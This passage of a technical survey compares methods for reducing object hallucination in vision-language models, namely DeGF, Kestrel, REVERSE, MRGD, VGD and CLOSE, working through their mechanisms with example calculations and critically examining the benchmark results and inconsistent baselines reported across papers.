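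### How DeGF uses the drawing

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether generated images reveal hallucinations. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe 1,000 COCO images, generated an image from each description and used CLIP to measure its similarity to the original. CHAIR-i tended to be higher when the two images were less similar (a correlation of −0.63).

To write the second answer, the LVLM predicts each token twice, once with the photograph v and once with the drawing v′. DeGF measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are using the Jensen–Shannon divergence d, which is zero when they are identical. It then combines the logits in one of two ways:

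- if d < 0.1: new logit(y) = logit(y | v) + 3 × logit(y | v′)
- if d ≥ 0.1: new logit(y) = 2 × logit(y | v) − logit(y | v′)

DeGF therefore treats a small difference as confirmation of the prediction and makes a correction when the difference is large. It corrects with VCD's formula, using the generated image in place of the noisy one, and also uses VCD's cutoff.

In the earlier example, "a woman sitting on a", the photograph shows a bench, but the model gives "chair" a logit of 2.5 and "bench" 2.0. The first answer said "chair", so the drawing generated from it shows a chair. Suppose that when the model sees the drawing instead, it gives "chair" 5.0 and "bench" 1.0. The divergence between the two distributions is about 0.12, so DeGF subtracts the logits for the drawing from twice the logits for the photograph. "Chair" gets 2 × 2.5 − 5.0 = 0 and "bench" gets 2 × 2.0 − 1.0 = 3.0, which raises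 the probability of "bench" from 38% to 95%.

The same arithmetic can remove a correct word. If the woman is on a chair, a good drawing of the correct answer could produce the same logits, and DeGF would again switch to "bench". A large divergence shows that the LVLM's predictions differ between the two pictures, but not which word is correct. If the LVLM is confident about a chair that isn't there, it gives "chair" a high probability with both pictures, so DeGF confirms the mistake. The generator never receives the photograph, so all the information about the photograph still comes from the LVLM.

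Confirmation also makes sampling less random. If both pictures give "chair" a logit of 2.5 and "bench" 2.0, the combined logits are 10 and 8, and the probability of "chair" rises from 62% to 88%. Sampling from the photograph alone at a temperature of 0.25 would produce the same probabilities. As with VCD, comparisons with ordinary sampling therefore exaggerate the value of the second picture.

### What DeGF adds to greedy decoding

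On POPE's random COCO questions, DeGF raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.13% to 89.03% with sampling, but only from 87.73% to 89.40% with greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, DeGF also made the model answer "no" more often. Recall fell from 87.13% to 83.73%, while the rise in precision implies that the share of absent objects the model wrongly confirmed fell from about 12% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues did not publish greedy results for the harder POPE questions.

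DeGF raised LLaVA-1.5's score on MME's hallucination subtasks from 562.50 with sampling to 644.44. That is a gain of about 82 points, but it is only about 39 points above the 604.99 that greedy decoding scored in the DMAS experiments. Counting and colour improved most, by 28 and 23 points over sampling. But InstructBLIP's position score fell from 79.58 to 58.33, so the generated images don't help with every kind of question.

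For captions of up to 64 tokens, DeGF lowered CHAIR-s on LLaVA-1.5 from 26.2% to 18.4% and raised recall from 58.5% to 62.7%, again compared with sampling. *ConVis* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar 26.0% for nucleus sampling on the same model, 22.4% for greedy decoding and 19.5% for beam search. If the gap between nucleus sampling and greedy decoding carries over, nearly half of DeGF's improvement comes from abandoning sampling.

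The earlier method ConVis generates four pictures from four sampled captions and always subtracts. Its CHAIR-s on LLaVA-1.5 was 18.4%, only about a point lower than beam search, but on MiniGPT-4 it was 23.5%, compared with 31.1% for beam search. DeGF's option to add as well as subtract seems useful. Its CHAIR-s was 21.0% when it always subtracted, 21.6% when it always added, and 18.4% when it chose between them by divergence.

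Park and colleagues found little benefit on POPE and suggest that a drawing based on a general caption may leave out the object in the question. DeGF therefore asks the LVLM to describe relevant details along with its yes/no answer. In one case, though, the LVLM answered "yes" when asked whether an image contained a tie, then described a wedding cake without mentioning a tie. Zhang and colleagues count the resulting drawing as a success because it matches the text, but it can't help answer the question. The generator, Stable Diffusion, also makes mistakes, and failed to draw a man wearing three neckties correctly. Even so, five versions of it gave similar results, with CHAIR-s between 17.9% and 19.3%.

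### Kestrel's evidence and verdicts

Kestrel gets new information from the photograph itself by using *SAM 3*, a segmentation model developed at Meta (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025). Given a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", SAM 3 finds every matching object and marks its pixels with a mask. It estimates separately whether the object is in the image, and its training included many phrases for absent objects. Both address the false matches that affect Grounding DINO, the detector in Woodpecker. On a benchmark that includes phrases for absent objects, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 3.3 for a small version of Grounding DINO and 72.8 for people.

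Kestrel starts by having the LVLM answer the question and restate it as a claim to check. The claim concerns existence, count, colour or position, and names one or two objects for SAM 3 to find. Kestrel then collects a copy of the image with the masks drawn on it, a box around each object and enlarged crops. It also rewrites the findings as text:

- **Existence:** whether SAM 3 found at least one match.
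- **Count:** the number of masks.
- **Colour:** a description that the LVLM writes after looking at the crop and the full image.
- **Position:** the location of the object's box or, for two objects, how the centres of their boxes compare.

Each piece of evidence has an identifier. An LVLM judge receives the claim and the evidence, and is told to ignore common sense and cite the items it relies on. It labels the claim supported, contradicted or insufficient, with a confidence between 0 and 1. An answer with several claims is rejected if any claim is confidently contradicted, and approved only if all of them are confidently supported.

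Kestrel changes an answer only if the judge cites evidence and the judge's confidence passes a threshold between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the type of claim. Otherwise it keeps the current answer and looks for better evidence in the next round. This avoids one of Woodpecker's problems, where missing information about a leather couch cast doubt on a true statement.

### One counting question through the loop

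MME includes the question "Are there three remotes in this image?" Suppose the image shows two remotes and a phone, and the LVLM wrongly answers "Yes". This example is invented, but its steps follow Kestrel's published prompts and rules:

1. The LVLM writes the claim "There are three remotes in the image" and labels it a count claim. The search target is just "remote", because the prompt doesn't allow numbers in the target.
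2. SAM 3 searches for "remote" and keeps matches with a confidence of at least 0.5. It returns two masks, and Kestrel adds a text item giving the count as two.
3. The judge compares the claim with the count, labels it contradicted with a confidence of 0.95, and cites the count.
4. The confidence is above the threshold, so the answer changes to "No". The LVLM proposes a new claim, that there are exactly two remotes.
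5. In the second and third rounds, SAM 3 again finds two remotes, and the judge labels the new claim supported. Kestrel stops with the answer "No".

The wrong "Yes" would have survived the first round if the judge's confidence in step 3 had been 0.7. If SAM 3 had mistaken the phone for a remote, its count of three would have supported the wrong answer. Such errors are a risk, since SAM 3 counted correctly in 93.8% of cases on the counting benchmark CountBench but only 86.2% on PixMo-Count, and repeating the same search may repeat the mistake.

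For claims about position, the centres of two boxes show which object is further left or higher in the picture, but not which is further away, so they aren't enough to answer another MME question, whether the sea is behind the people.

### Gains on POPE and MME

Mao and colleagues tested Kestrel on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, both much stronger than LLaVA-1.5. Kestrel raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on POPE by an average of 3.31 points.

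| Image source | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 89.00% → 91.53% | 86.92% → 89.30% | 86.20% → 87.53% |
| A-OKVQA | 92.36% → 93.46% | 86.67% → 91.73% | 81.87% → 86.76% |
| GQA | 90.70% → 91.67% | 83.63% → 90.33% | 81.50% → 86.27% |

The average gain was 2.1 points on COCO and 4.1 on GQA. In contrast, MARINE, which relies on a detector limited to COCO's categories, helped more on COCO images. InternVL3.5 gained 3.03 points on average, with a similar pattern.

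Kestrel helped much more on popular and adversarial questions than on random ones in A-OKVQA and GQA. The three settings differ in how they choose absent objects, so Kestrel probably helped mainly by removing false "yes" answers. An optional prompt in the first stage also favours "no", because it double-checks the LVLM's first answer only when that answer is "Yes". Mao and colleagues report neither recall nor the share of "yes" answers, so it isn't clear how many objects Kestrel wrongly rejected when they were present. They also don't say whether the unmodified models used greedy decoding.

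On MME's hallucination subtasks, Qwen3-VL rose from 731.66 to 760.00 points. Counting and position each gained 11.67, existence gained 5 and colour didn't change. InternVL3.5 gained 20 points in total. These gains represent few answers, since correcting one can add 5 points if the other answer about the same image is already right. With 60 questions in each of the four subtasks, about six corrected answers out of 240 could explain Qwen3-VL's whole gain.

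Both benchmarks contain only yes/no questions, and Kestrel's prompt specifies which type of claim the LVLM should write, so the results don't measure how well Kestrel would extract and check the many claims in a long description.

Mao and colleagues also ran a human preference study with 60 cases. Annotators saw, in random order, the outputs of Kestrel, DeGF, Woodpecker, VCD and RITUAL, which adds predictions from a transformed copy of the image. They chose Kestrel's output in 41 cases (68.3%), and DeGF came next with eight. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for Kestrel is about 56% to 79%. The paper doesn't say how many annotators took part or how the researchers chose the cases. The methods would usually give the same answer to ordinary POPE questions, so the cases must have been unusual or the outputs must have included more than "yes" or "no". If annotators saw Kestrel's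 cited evidence, the explanation may have influenced their choices as much as the answer did.

### Which parts of Kestrel matter

Mao and colleagues removed parts of Kestrel and measured Qwen3-VL's average accuracy on the 9,000 COCO questions in POPE.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified Qwen3-VL | 87.37% |
| Self-refinement alone | 87.44% |
| Grounding tool alone | 87.50% |
| Full loop without the tool or its text evidence | 87.58% |
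| Full loop with the tool but without text evidence | 88.61% |
| Without claim-level verification | 89.05% |
| Without self-refinement | 89.16% |
| Without the evidence threshold for changes | 89.30% |
| Full system | 89.45% |

Self-refinement and the tool each help little alone, adding about 6 and 12 correct answers respectively out of 9,000 questions. The full system answers about 187 more questions correctly than the unmodified model. Most of that gain depends on combining SAM 3 with a judge and giving the judge SAM 3's findings as text. Without the text, the judge has to interpret the marked-up images itself, and accuracy falls by 0.84 percentage points.

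Repeated rounds improve accuracy only slightly, from 89.28% after one round to 89.45% after two, a difference of about 15 questions. The full process takes about 24 times as long as an ordinary answer. The threshold for changes also adds only 0.15 points, too little to show that it prevents many harmful corrections. The stopping rule is unclear. Mao and colleagues say Kestrel stops early after two supported verdicts in a row, but only 4,978 of the 9,000 questions reached a second round.

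### When the judge made the original error

Kestrel uses an LVLM as its judge, apparently the same one that wrote the answer. If the model misread the image, it may misread it again. A second check by the same model helps little by itself, since the loop without SAM 3 answered only about 19 more questions correctly than unmodified Qwen3-VL.

Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) tested such reviews in *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?* by having several LVLMs name the object in a given region of a crowded scene. Asking a model to review and refine its own answer lowered accuracy by up to 10.18 points. Accuracy rose by up to about 5 points when the same model instead saw a crop or a marked copy of the image, judged whether its label was right, and used that verdict to answer again. A model can therefore catch some of its own errors if it gets a clearer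 view and a narrower question, and Kestrel's crops and claims provide both.

However, better evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A correct count from SAM 3, for example, helps only if the judge accepts it. When Liao and colleagues gave models the correct label, LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly 94.80% of the time and CogVLM only 77.04%. With MARINE, LVLMs also made mistakes even when given a perfect list of objects.

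Kestrel's colour evidence is the most at risk of repeating the LVLM's errors, because the LVLM writes it. If the model mistakes a blue bag for a green one in both the full image and the crop, the judge receives a false description and can cite it as evidence. Colour was the only subtask on which Qwen3-VL didn't improve, although its score of 193.33 out of 200 left little room for improvement. The judge's confidence also comes from the LVLM, and Mao and colleagues don't test whether more confident verdicts are more often right.

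LVLMs trained to reason step by step also have trouble noticing their own errors. In an experiment in *Sherlock* (2025), a language model inserted a mistake into the first half of an LVLM's reasoning, and the LVLM continued from there. Even VL-Rethinker, a model trained with reinforcement learning, used words such as "wait" or "check" in fewer than 10% of cases, and those signs of doubt didn't always lead to a correct answer.

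Training may make self-correction more useful. *Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also found that LVLMs struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback or fine-tuning. But when the researchers paired better and worse answers from the models' own correction attempts and trained the models on those pairs with DPO, their first answers improved.

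## REVERSE and other trained verifiers

Kestrel's judge is an ordinary LVLM, not specially trained to check answers. Developers can also train a verifier for the job. REVERSE, the method in *Generate, but Verify* (April 2025), trains the LVLM itself to label doubtful phrases as it writes, then go back and replace them. Three later methods, MRGD, VGD and CLOSE, leave the LVLM unchanged and train a separate scorer. All four have a setting that adjusts the balance between reducing hallucination and keeping detail.

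### How REVERSE learns to label phrases

REVERSE's training data start from the 665,000 instruction samples used for LLaVA-1.5. Software puts a start marker before each noun phrase in an answer and a "confident" marker after it. To create wrong answers, simple rules change yes/no answers and counts, and GPT-4o-mini replaces a phrase in longer answers. An "unconfident" marker follows the false phrase, and the answer stops there because the rest might no longer make sense. The final dataset has 1.3 million samples with 6.8 million question-answer pairs, 2.9 million of which have a wrong answer.

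One sample asks what feature is visible on the back of a bus. The correct answer is "The back of the bus features an advertisement", and the altered copy ends with "a window" and the unconfident marker. Training on that copy with the ordinary loss would teach the model to write "a window". REVERSE avoids this with a mask m:

loss = −Σ m_i × log p(y_i | v, x, y_<i)

The mask is 0 for words inside a false phrase and 1 for everything else, including the markers. The model still receives a false phrase such as "a window" as context, so it learns to produce the unconfident marker after the phrase without learning to produce the phrase itself. Obliviate's unlearning term, by contrast, lowers the probability of hallucinated phrases.

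### One correction, step by step

While generating, REVERSE tracks the probability of the unconfident marker. That probability is usually low even after a hallucination, so waiting for the marker to appear would miss most errors. REVERSE instead acts when the probability passes a small threshold, 0.003 for LLaVA models, which developers have to set separately for each base model. The conference slides for *Generate, but Verify* use the bus sentence to illustrate a correction. With the details of the published algorithm added, it runs as follows:

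1. The model writes "The back of the bus" and closes both noun phrases with the confident marker. The probability of the unconfident marker stays near zero.
2. It continues with "features a window". The probability of the unconfident marker rises to 0.87, far above the threshold.
3. REVERSE deletes everything after the last confident marker, which leaves "The back of the bus". It also adds a hint to the user's question that lists "a window" as a potentially incorrect phrase.
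4. The model samples a new continuation at a slightly higher temperature and writes "features an advertisement". The probability of the unconfident marker is again near zero, so REVERSE accepts the phrase and later removes the markers.

If the new phrase also fails, REVERSE tries again and gradually raises the temperature. After ten failed attempts, it goes back to the last punctuation mark, since the problem may lie earlier in the sentence. After 50 attempts in total, it returns the answer with a warning. REVERSE doesn't ban the rejected words, because banning common ones such as "a" or "the" made the text less fluent. The hint works partly because 20% of the training samples included a hint.

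### What training and resampling each contribute

The paper adds REVERSE's parts to LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time and tests each version on AMBER.

| Version | CHAIR | Cover | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| REVERSE training only | 7.2% | 53.2% | 36.3% |
| Training and resampling | 6.0% | 51.0% | 30.5% |
| Training, resampling and rewritten prompt | 6.0% | 52.2% | 30.4% |

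Training alone makes descriptions slightly fuller (higher Cover) and lowers the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, but about as many descriptions contain an error (Hal) as before. Nearly all of the drop in Hal comes from resampling. Adding the hint to the prompt recovers about a point of Cover.

The labels are only a rough guide to which descriptions contain errors. Across all 1,004 AMBER images, REVERSE found nothing to correct in 37% of cases. The paper presents this as efficient because CHAIR was only 5.1% in those cases, against an average of 7.2%. But these figures imply a CHAIR of 8.4% in the other cases, which is not much higher, so the check misses many hallucinations.

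A lower threshold catches more hallucinations, but the model also describes much less of the image. Lowering it from 0.003 to 0.0003 cuts Hal from 30.4% to 10.2% and Cover from 52.2% to 26.9%, while CHAIR falls only from 6.0% to 4.0%. These figures imply that the model names about half as many objects overall at the stricter setting, and about a third as many absent ones. Naming half as many objects at the same accuracy would have halved the number of absent ones, so most of the reduction comes from saying less.

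At the default thresholds, the effect on AMBER is uncertain for the other two models in the paper. Hal fell from 36.6% to 35.5% on LLaVA-MORE-8B and from 35.9% to 34.4% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but both 95% confidence intervals include the unmodified model's score. The improvement on COCO captions was clearer. CHAIR-s fell from 52.0% to 42.4% on LLaVA-MORE-8B and from 45.8% to 39.4% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

### Unanswerable and difficult questions

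HaloQuest has more than 600 questions. Some assume something false about the image, some ask for information the image doesn't contain, and the rest are answerable but visually difficult. Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the answers, and the table shows the percentage correct.

| Model | Threshold | False premise | Insufficient context | Visually difficult | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unmodified | 17.1 | 10.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
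| | 0.003 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| | 0.0003 | 29.4 | 58.8 | 18.7 | 32.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Unmodified | 15.8 | 7.4 | 43.4 | 22.4 |
| | 0.003 | 30.0 | 11.7 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| | 0.0003 | 39.5 | 38.1 | 30.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No REVERSE | 25.4 | 26.4 | 51.6 | 33.5 |
| | 0.01 | 42.9 | 55.5 | 41.8 | 45.1 |

REVERSE did better than the baselines on unanswerable questions and worse on difficult ones in every case. Much of this probably comes from a second prompt. REVERSE often returned a blank answer, which the researchers took as a sign that the question was unanswerable, so they asked again and told the model to point out the false premise or missing information instead of answering. This helps if the question has a false premise, but if the question is merely hard, it steers the model away from an answer it might have got right. The baselines received only the original questions,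 so the test doesn't show how much the second prompt would have helped them.

The same procedure raised LLaVA-1.5's MMHal-Bench score from 2.11 to 2.56 at the default threshold and to 3.28 at the stricter one. LLaVA-MORE's score fell from 2.50 to 2.28 at the default threshold but rose to 2.93 at the stricter one. Sun and colleagues warned that evasive answers can score well on this benchmark.

REVERSE helps little on yes/no questions, where resampling can only repeat or flip the answer. With REVERSE, LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE stayed at 85.9, and its score on MME's hallucination subtasks fell from 648 to 602.

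### A reward model that chooses sentences

Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, train a separate model to judge the LVLM's text. Their method, multimodal reward-guided decoding (MRGD), has the LVLM write 30 candidates for the next sentence, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats this until the caption ends. The score combines two rewards:

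score = w × hallucination reward + (1 − w) × recall reward

The hallucination reward comes from PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, which Mañas and colleagues fine-tuned on pairs of better and worse answers. Many of the pairs come from RLHF-V and POVID. The loss uses the same Bradley–Terry comparison as DPO and adds two terms that push rewards towards 1 for better answers and 0 for worse ones:

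loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) + (r(better) − 1)² + r(worse)²

The recall reward needs no new training. The object detector OWLv2 lists the objects in the image, and software estimates what share of them the caption mentions, counting words with similar meanings as matches.

Suppose one candidate has a hallucination reward of 0.9 and a recall reward of 0.3, while a more detailed candidate has rewards of 0.6 and 0.8. The first scores higher at w = 1 (0.9 to 0.6), but the more detailed one scores higher at w = 0.5 (0.7 to 0.6). Users can therefore adjust the balance between precision and recall for each request without retraining. The table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

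| Setting | COCO CHAIR-s | COCO recall | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 48.9% | 81.3% | 31.8% | 49.3% |
| w = 1 | 18.2% | 76.0% | 15.9% | 52.4% |
| w = 0.5 | 22.5% | 78.6% | 25.4% | 60.8% |
| w = 0.25 | 32.6% | 81.6% | 37.7% | 63.8% |
| w = 0 | 73.4% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

At w = 1, MRGD halved Hal on AMBER while Cover rose by three points. On COCO, w = 0.25 cut CHAIR-s by a third while keeping recall at the level of greedy decoding. Without the hallucination reward (w = 0), the search favours sentences that name as many objects as possible, and most captions contain an error. In one example, greedy decoding described an otter as a brown bear. MRGD correctly described a "black otter" at w = 1, but at w = 0 it mentioned an otter and added a boat that wasn't there.

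The improvement comes from the reward rather than a wider search, since beam search with 30 beams raised CHAIR-s to 55.0%. Training the reward model also matters. When Mañas and colleagues replaced it with SigLIP, a ready-made model that matches images with text, CHAIR-s at w = 1 was 28.0% and recall was lower. More training data didn't necessarily help, since adding 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V raised CHAIR-s at w = 0.5 from 22.5% to 29.7%, although RLAIF-V's data had worked well for DPO.

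The same reward models also worked on newer LVLMs. At w = 1, Hal fell from 35.4% to 25.2% on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and from 25.7% to 18.2% on SmolVLM-2. Cover stayed within a point of greedy decoding on both models. MRGD can't correct an error that appears in all 30 candidates, and Mañas and colleagues did not test it on yes/no questions.

### VGD: a classifier that reads attention

A verifier can also check single words using the LVLM's internal values. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, verifier-guided decoding (VGD). For each object word, a logistic regression classifier receives every head's attention to the image and to the first input token, plus three measures of the model's confidence, which comes to 2,051 numbers for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers trained the classifier on more than 4,000 object mentions that CHAIR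 had labelled as real or hallucinated. If the estimated risk of hallucination is too high, VGD deletes the word, bans it and its synonyms, and lets the LVLM continue from there.

VGD's experiments may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about attention and hallucination. When Yang and colleagues hid an object in the image, one head moved attention from the image to the first token, while another moved it from the first token to recent words. Averaging over heads can cancel out such opposite changes. On LLaVA-1.5, average attention to the image separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUC of 0.81, compared with about 0.93 for the full attention pattern and 0.70 to 0.73 for the model's confidence alone.

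With a threshold meant to keep 90% of real mentions, VGD cut AMBER's CHAIR score by 43.6% and kept 99.6% of the original Cover.

### CLOSE: asking the model about each object

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, November 2026) similarly checks and rolls back, but its verifier doesn't learn from labelled hallucinations. Whenever the LVLM first mentions an object, CLOSE queries it separately, without the caption, about whether that object is in the image. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated. The probability of "yes" separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95.

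This probability is hard to use directly because the cutoff that rejects the same 35% of mentions is 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5 but 0.9999 on Qwen3-VL. The models also confirmed 38% to 56% of their hallucinations, often as confidently as they confirmed real objects.

To catch some of these, CLOSE trains a linear scorer on the LVLM's hidden states. It first estimates which mentions are suspicious from four signals:

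- how little the hidden state changes when a plain grey picture replaces the image
- how unusual the hidden state is compared with those of earlier mentions
- how far the hidden states have drifted from the visual information since the caption began
- how uncertain the model was about the word in a late layer

The most suspicious 12.5% of mentions serve as examples of hallucinations and the least suspicious half as examples of real objects. CLOSE then combines the scorer's output s with the probability of "yes", p:

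risk = 0.7 × rank(1 − p) + 0.3 × rank(s)

Each rank is the share of earlier mentions stored in memory that have a lower value. CLOSE rejects a mention if its risk is among the highest q% in the memory. The memory starts with mentions from 100 to 200 unlabelled images and grows during use. CLOSE updates the threshold every 10 images and retrains the scorer every 100.

In a published example, LLaVA-1.5 described a woman in a restaurant and mentioned a handbag on the floor that wasn't there. If the handbag's rank were 0.9 for the model's uncertainty and 0.8 for the scorer, its risk would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. CLOSE would reject it at q = 20% if 80% of stored mentions had a risk below 0.75. In the actual run, CLOSE went back and banned the word, then rejected a clock that LLaVA-1.5 added in the new text. The final caption contained neither, but it described several bottles scattered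 around the table when only one was visible.

Models often refer to a banned object in another form. In one caption, the model replaced "bowl" with "bowel" and "microwave" with "microwaving". CLOSE uses a table of spellings, synonyms and related words to catch these substitutes. If the LVLM keeps generating banned objects, CLOSE ends or deletes the sentence.

Most of the reduction in hallucination came from asking the model questions. On COCO at q = 20%, CHAIR-s on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 50.0% to 30.6% with the questions alone and to 29.2% with the scorer added. The scorer mainly helped by reducing the number of real objects lost from 76 to 50, out of 1,232. Retraining it during use hardly changed how well CLOSE separated real from hallucinated objects. CLOSE is also not entirely "label-free", because Wang and Lai used labelled images to choose which layers to read.

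### How much detail each verifier gives up

The table compares the four methods on AMBER with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each cell gives Hal, then Cover. The unmodified model's scores differ slightly between studies because the studies used different test settings.

| Method | Unmodified | Milder setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVERSE | 36.4% / 51.0% | 30.4% / 52.2% | 10.2% / 26.9% |
| MRGD | 31.8% / 49.3% | 25.4% / 60.8% | 15.9% / 52.4% |
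| VGD | 36.4% / 51.0% | 19.1% / 50.8% | 8.2% / 38.2% |
| CLOSE | 36.0% / 51.7% | 9.6% / 50.3% (q = 20%) | 1.8% / 35.5% (q = 50%) |

CLOSE has the lowest hallucination rates, and MRGD is the only method that clearly adds detail. VGD and CLOSE lose far less detail than REVERSE for a similar reduction in hallucination, probably because they target individual objects and ban them outright.

CLOSE also worked on newer models. On Qwen3-VL-8B at q = 20%, Hal fell from 60.1% to 22.7% and Cover from 74.5% to 70.8%. But q controls how many mentions CLOSE rejects regardless of how many are wrong, so a high setting removes many correct mentions when a model makes few errors. Only about 16% of the objects that Qwen2.5-VL-7B named on COCO were hallucinations. At q = 35%, CLOSE removed most of those but also 246 of the 1,083 real objects.

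Some of the remaining errors are miscounts by CHAIR's software, which counts the colour orange as a fruit, "seated" as a seat and the phrase "no dog" as a dog. Such miscounts made up 127 of the 440 hallucinations it found in Qwen3-VL's original COCO captions, and 123 of the 137 left after CLOSE at q = 35%.

A more serious problem is that CLOSE normally checks only objects in the benchmark's vocabulary, so an LVLM can replace a rejected object with an equally false one that neither CLOSE nor the benchmark covers. For example, after CLOSE rejected a toaster in one Qwen3-VL caption, the model replaced it with a blender, which wasn't in the image either.

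Wang and Lai measured this on 500 AMBER images by having Claude Opus 5.5 judge every noun in Qwen3-VL's captions. At q = 35%, CLOSE removed all the hallucinations within the official vocabulary, but those outside it rose from 153 to 210, so the total fell by only about a third, from 312 to 210. When they extended the check to a much larger list of nouns, the total fell to 9, but the captions also lost 24% of the real objects.

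## The three approaches on one model: hallucination, detail and general ability

Researchers have tested most remedies on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it is the best model for comparing the three approaches. The lowest published hallucination rates generally come from fine-tuned models and from verifiers that check each object, and several of these methods lose little detail. But the figures come from papers with different test settings, and the papers disagree about whether some methods help at all.

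### Captioning scores side by side

The table's unmarked rows come from *Generate, but Verify*, the paper that introduced REVERSE. The rows marked † come from the study of OPA-DPO by Yang and colleagues. The table omits their CHAIR-s scores because they used a different set of images for that measure.

| Approach | Method | CHAIR-s | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unmodified | 50.0% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
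| Training-free | VCD | 48.6% | – | – |
| Training-free | OPERA | 47.8% | 32.0% | 49.6% |
| Attention, with a second model | AGLA | 43.0% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | End-of-sequence loss (Yue and colleagues) | 40.2% | 22.7% | 49.1% |
| Preference fine-tuning | HA-DPO | 38.2% | 30.9% | 49.8% |
| External verifier | Woodpecker | 45.8% | 30.4% | 48.9% |
| Fine-tuning and self-checking | REVERSE, default threshold | 37.0% | 30.4% | 52.2% |
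| None | Unmodified † | – | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| Preference fine-tuning | HA-DPO † | – | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| Preference fine-tuning | RLAIF-V † | – | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| Preference fine-tuning | OPA-DPO † | – | 11.6% | 47.9% |

AGLA combines the LVLM's predictions for the whole image with its predictions for a masked copy. It uses a second model, BLIP, to decide what to mask, so it isn't training-free in the narrow sense.

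The ranking depends on the test. HA-DPO does 2 points better than the end-of-sequence loss on CHAIR-s but 8 points worse on Hal. Small differences also mean little. VCD's 1.4-point advantage over the unmodified model is seven captions out of 500, and *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) reports a margin of ±2.8 points for its own greedy CHAIR-s baseline on LLaVA-1.5.

The REVERSE paper reports its own runs for only some of these tests, such as OPERA on AMBER and Woodpecker on COCO. It takes most of the other figures from earlier papers, including both of HA-DPO's AMBER scores. Its AMBER scores for the unmodified model are identical to those in the 2023 AMBER paper. A method's "before" and "after" figures may therefore come from different runs with different settings.

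### Methods that help in one paper and hurt in another

*ONLY* (2025) provides a third comparison. It introduced a training-free method of the same name and used Woodpecker as one of its baselines. Fazli and colleagues provide a fourth, in which they tested six methods on three models. The table shows where these papers contradict one another on LLaVA-1.5.

| Method and test | One result | Another result |
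|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO, AMBER Hal | 36.4% → 30.9% (*Generate, but Verify*) | 34.7% → 35.6% (Yang and colleagues) |
| AGLA, CHAIR-s | 50.0% → 43.0% (*Generate, but Verify*) | 46.6% → 55.2% (Fazli and colleagues) |
| VCD, CHAIR-s | 50.0% → 48.6% (*Generate, but Verify*) | 46.6% → 53.8% (Fazli and colleagues) |
| Woodpecker, CHAIR-s | 50.0% → 45.8% (*Generate, but Verify*) | 55.0% → 57.6% (*ONLY*) |
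| VCD, MME hallucination subtasks | 648.3 → 604.7 (*Generate, but Verify*) | 565.3 → 604.7 (Yin and colleagues) |

For HA-DPO, the result from Yang and colleagues deserves more weight because they ran the released model and the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 themselves, both with greedy decoding, whereas the other figure was copied. In both papers, HA-DPO makes answers slightly worse on MMHal-Bench, with the average grade falling from 2.11 to 1.97 in one and from 2.01 to 1.89 in the other.

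Random sampling probably explains AGLA's poor result. Fazli and colleagues used greedy decoding for the unmodified models, but kept AGLA's default random sampling on the models it was designed for. They had to write a separate decoding program to run AGLA on LLaVA-NeXT, and there it lowered CHAIR-s from 33.0% to 29.6%. Sampling may also have hurt VCD, which normally samples.

The disagreement over Woodpecker is harder to explain. The negative result comes from captions of up to 128 tokens. With a limit of 64 tokens, *ONLY* shows Woodpecker lowering CHAIR-i from 9.4% to 7.5%, so the method may work better on short captions.

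The MME row lists the same VCD score twice. Yin and colleagues' study of DMAS compares it with a baseline that used sampling, so VCD appears to gain 39 points. *Generate, but Verify* compares it with a much stronger baseline, so VCD appears to lose 44. OPERA's score of 592.3 also appears in both papers, as a gain in one and a loss in the other.

### The same unmodified model, different scores

Baselines differ between papers by more than most methods improve on them. For the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) report a Hal of 22.4% in *SAKED*, Fazli and colleagues report 31.3%, and Yin and colleagues report 47.7%. DMAS lowered Hal from 47.7% to 20.9%, which is only 1.5 points below the unmodified model's score in *SAKED*. The 47.7% probably comes from sampling, since it is close to the 48.1% in the CAAC paper. A shorter length limit could explain the 22.4%.

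Caption length also has a large effect on CHAIR-s. In *ONLY*, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 scores 26.2% with captions of up to 64 tokens and 55.0% with captions of up to 128.

Published baselines for Qwen2.5-VL range from about 23% to 47%. In their study of contrastive decoding, Bendre and colleagues measured 22.8% with greedy decoding on the 7B model. Li and colleagues used the prompt "Please describe the image in detail" and measured 40.0% with greedy decoding and 36.0% with beam search. Yin and colleagues measured 47.4% with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. *Generate, but Verify* reports 45.8% for a 3B version its team fine-tuned on LLaVA's instruction data.

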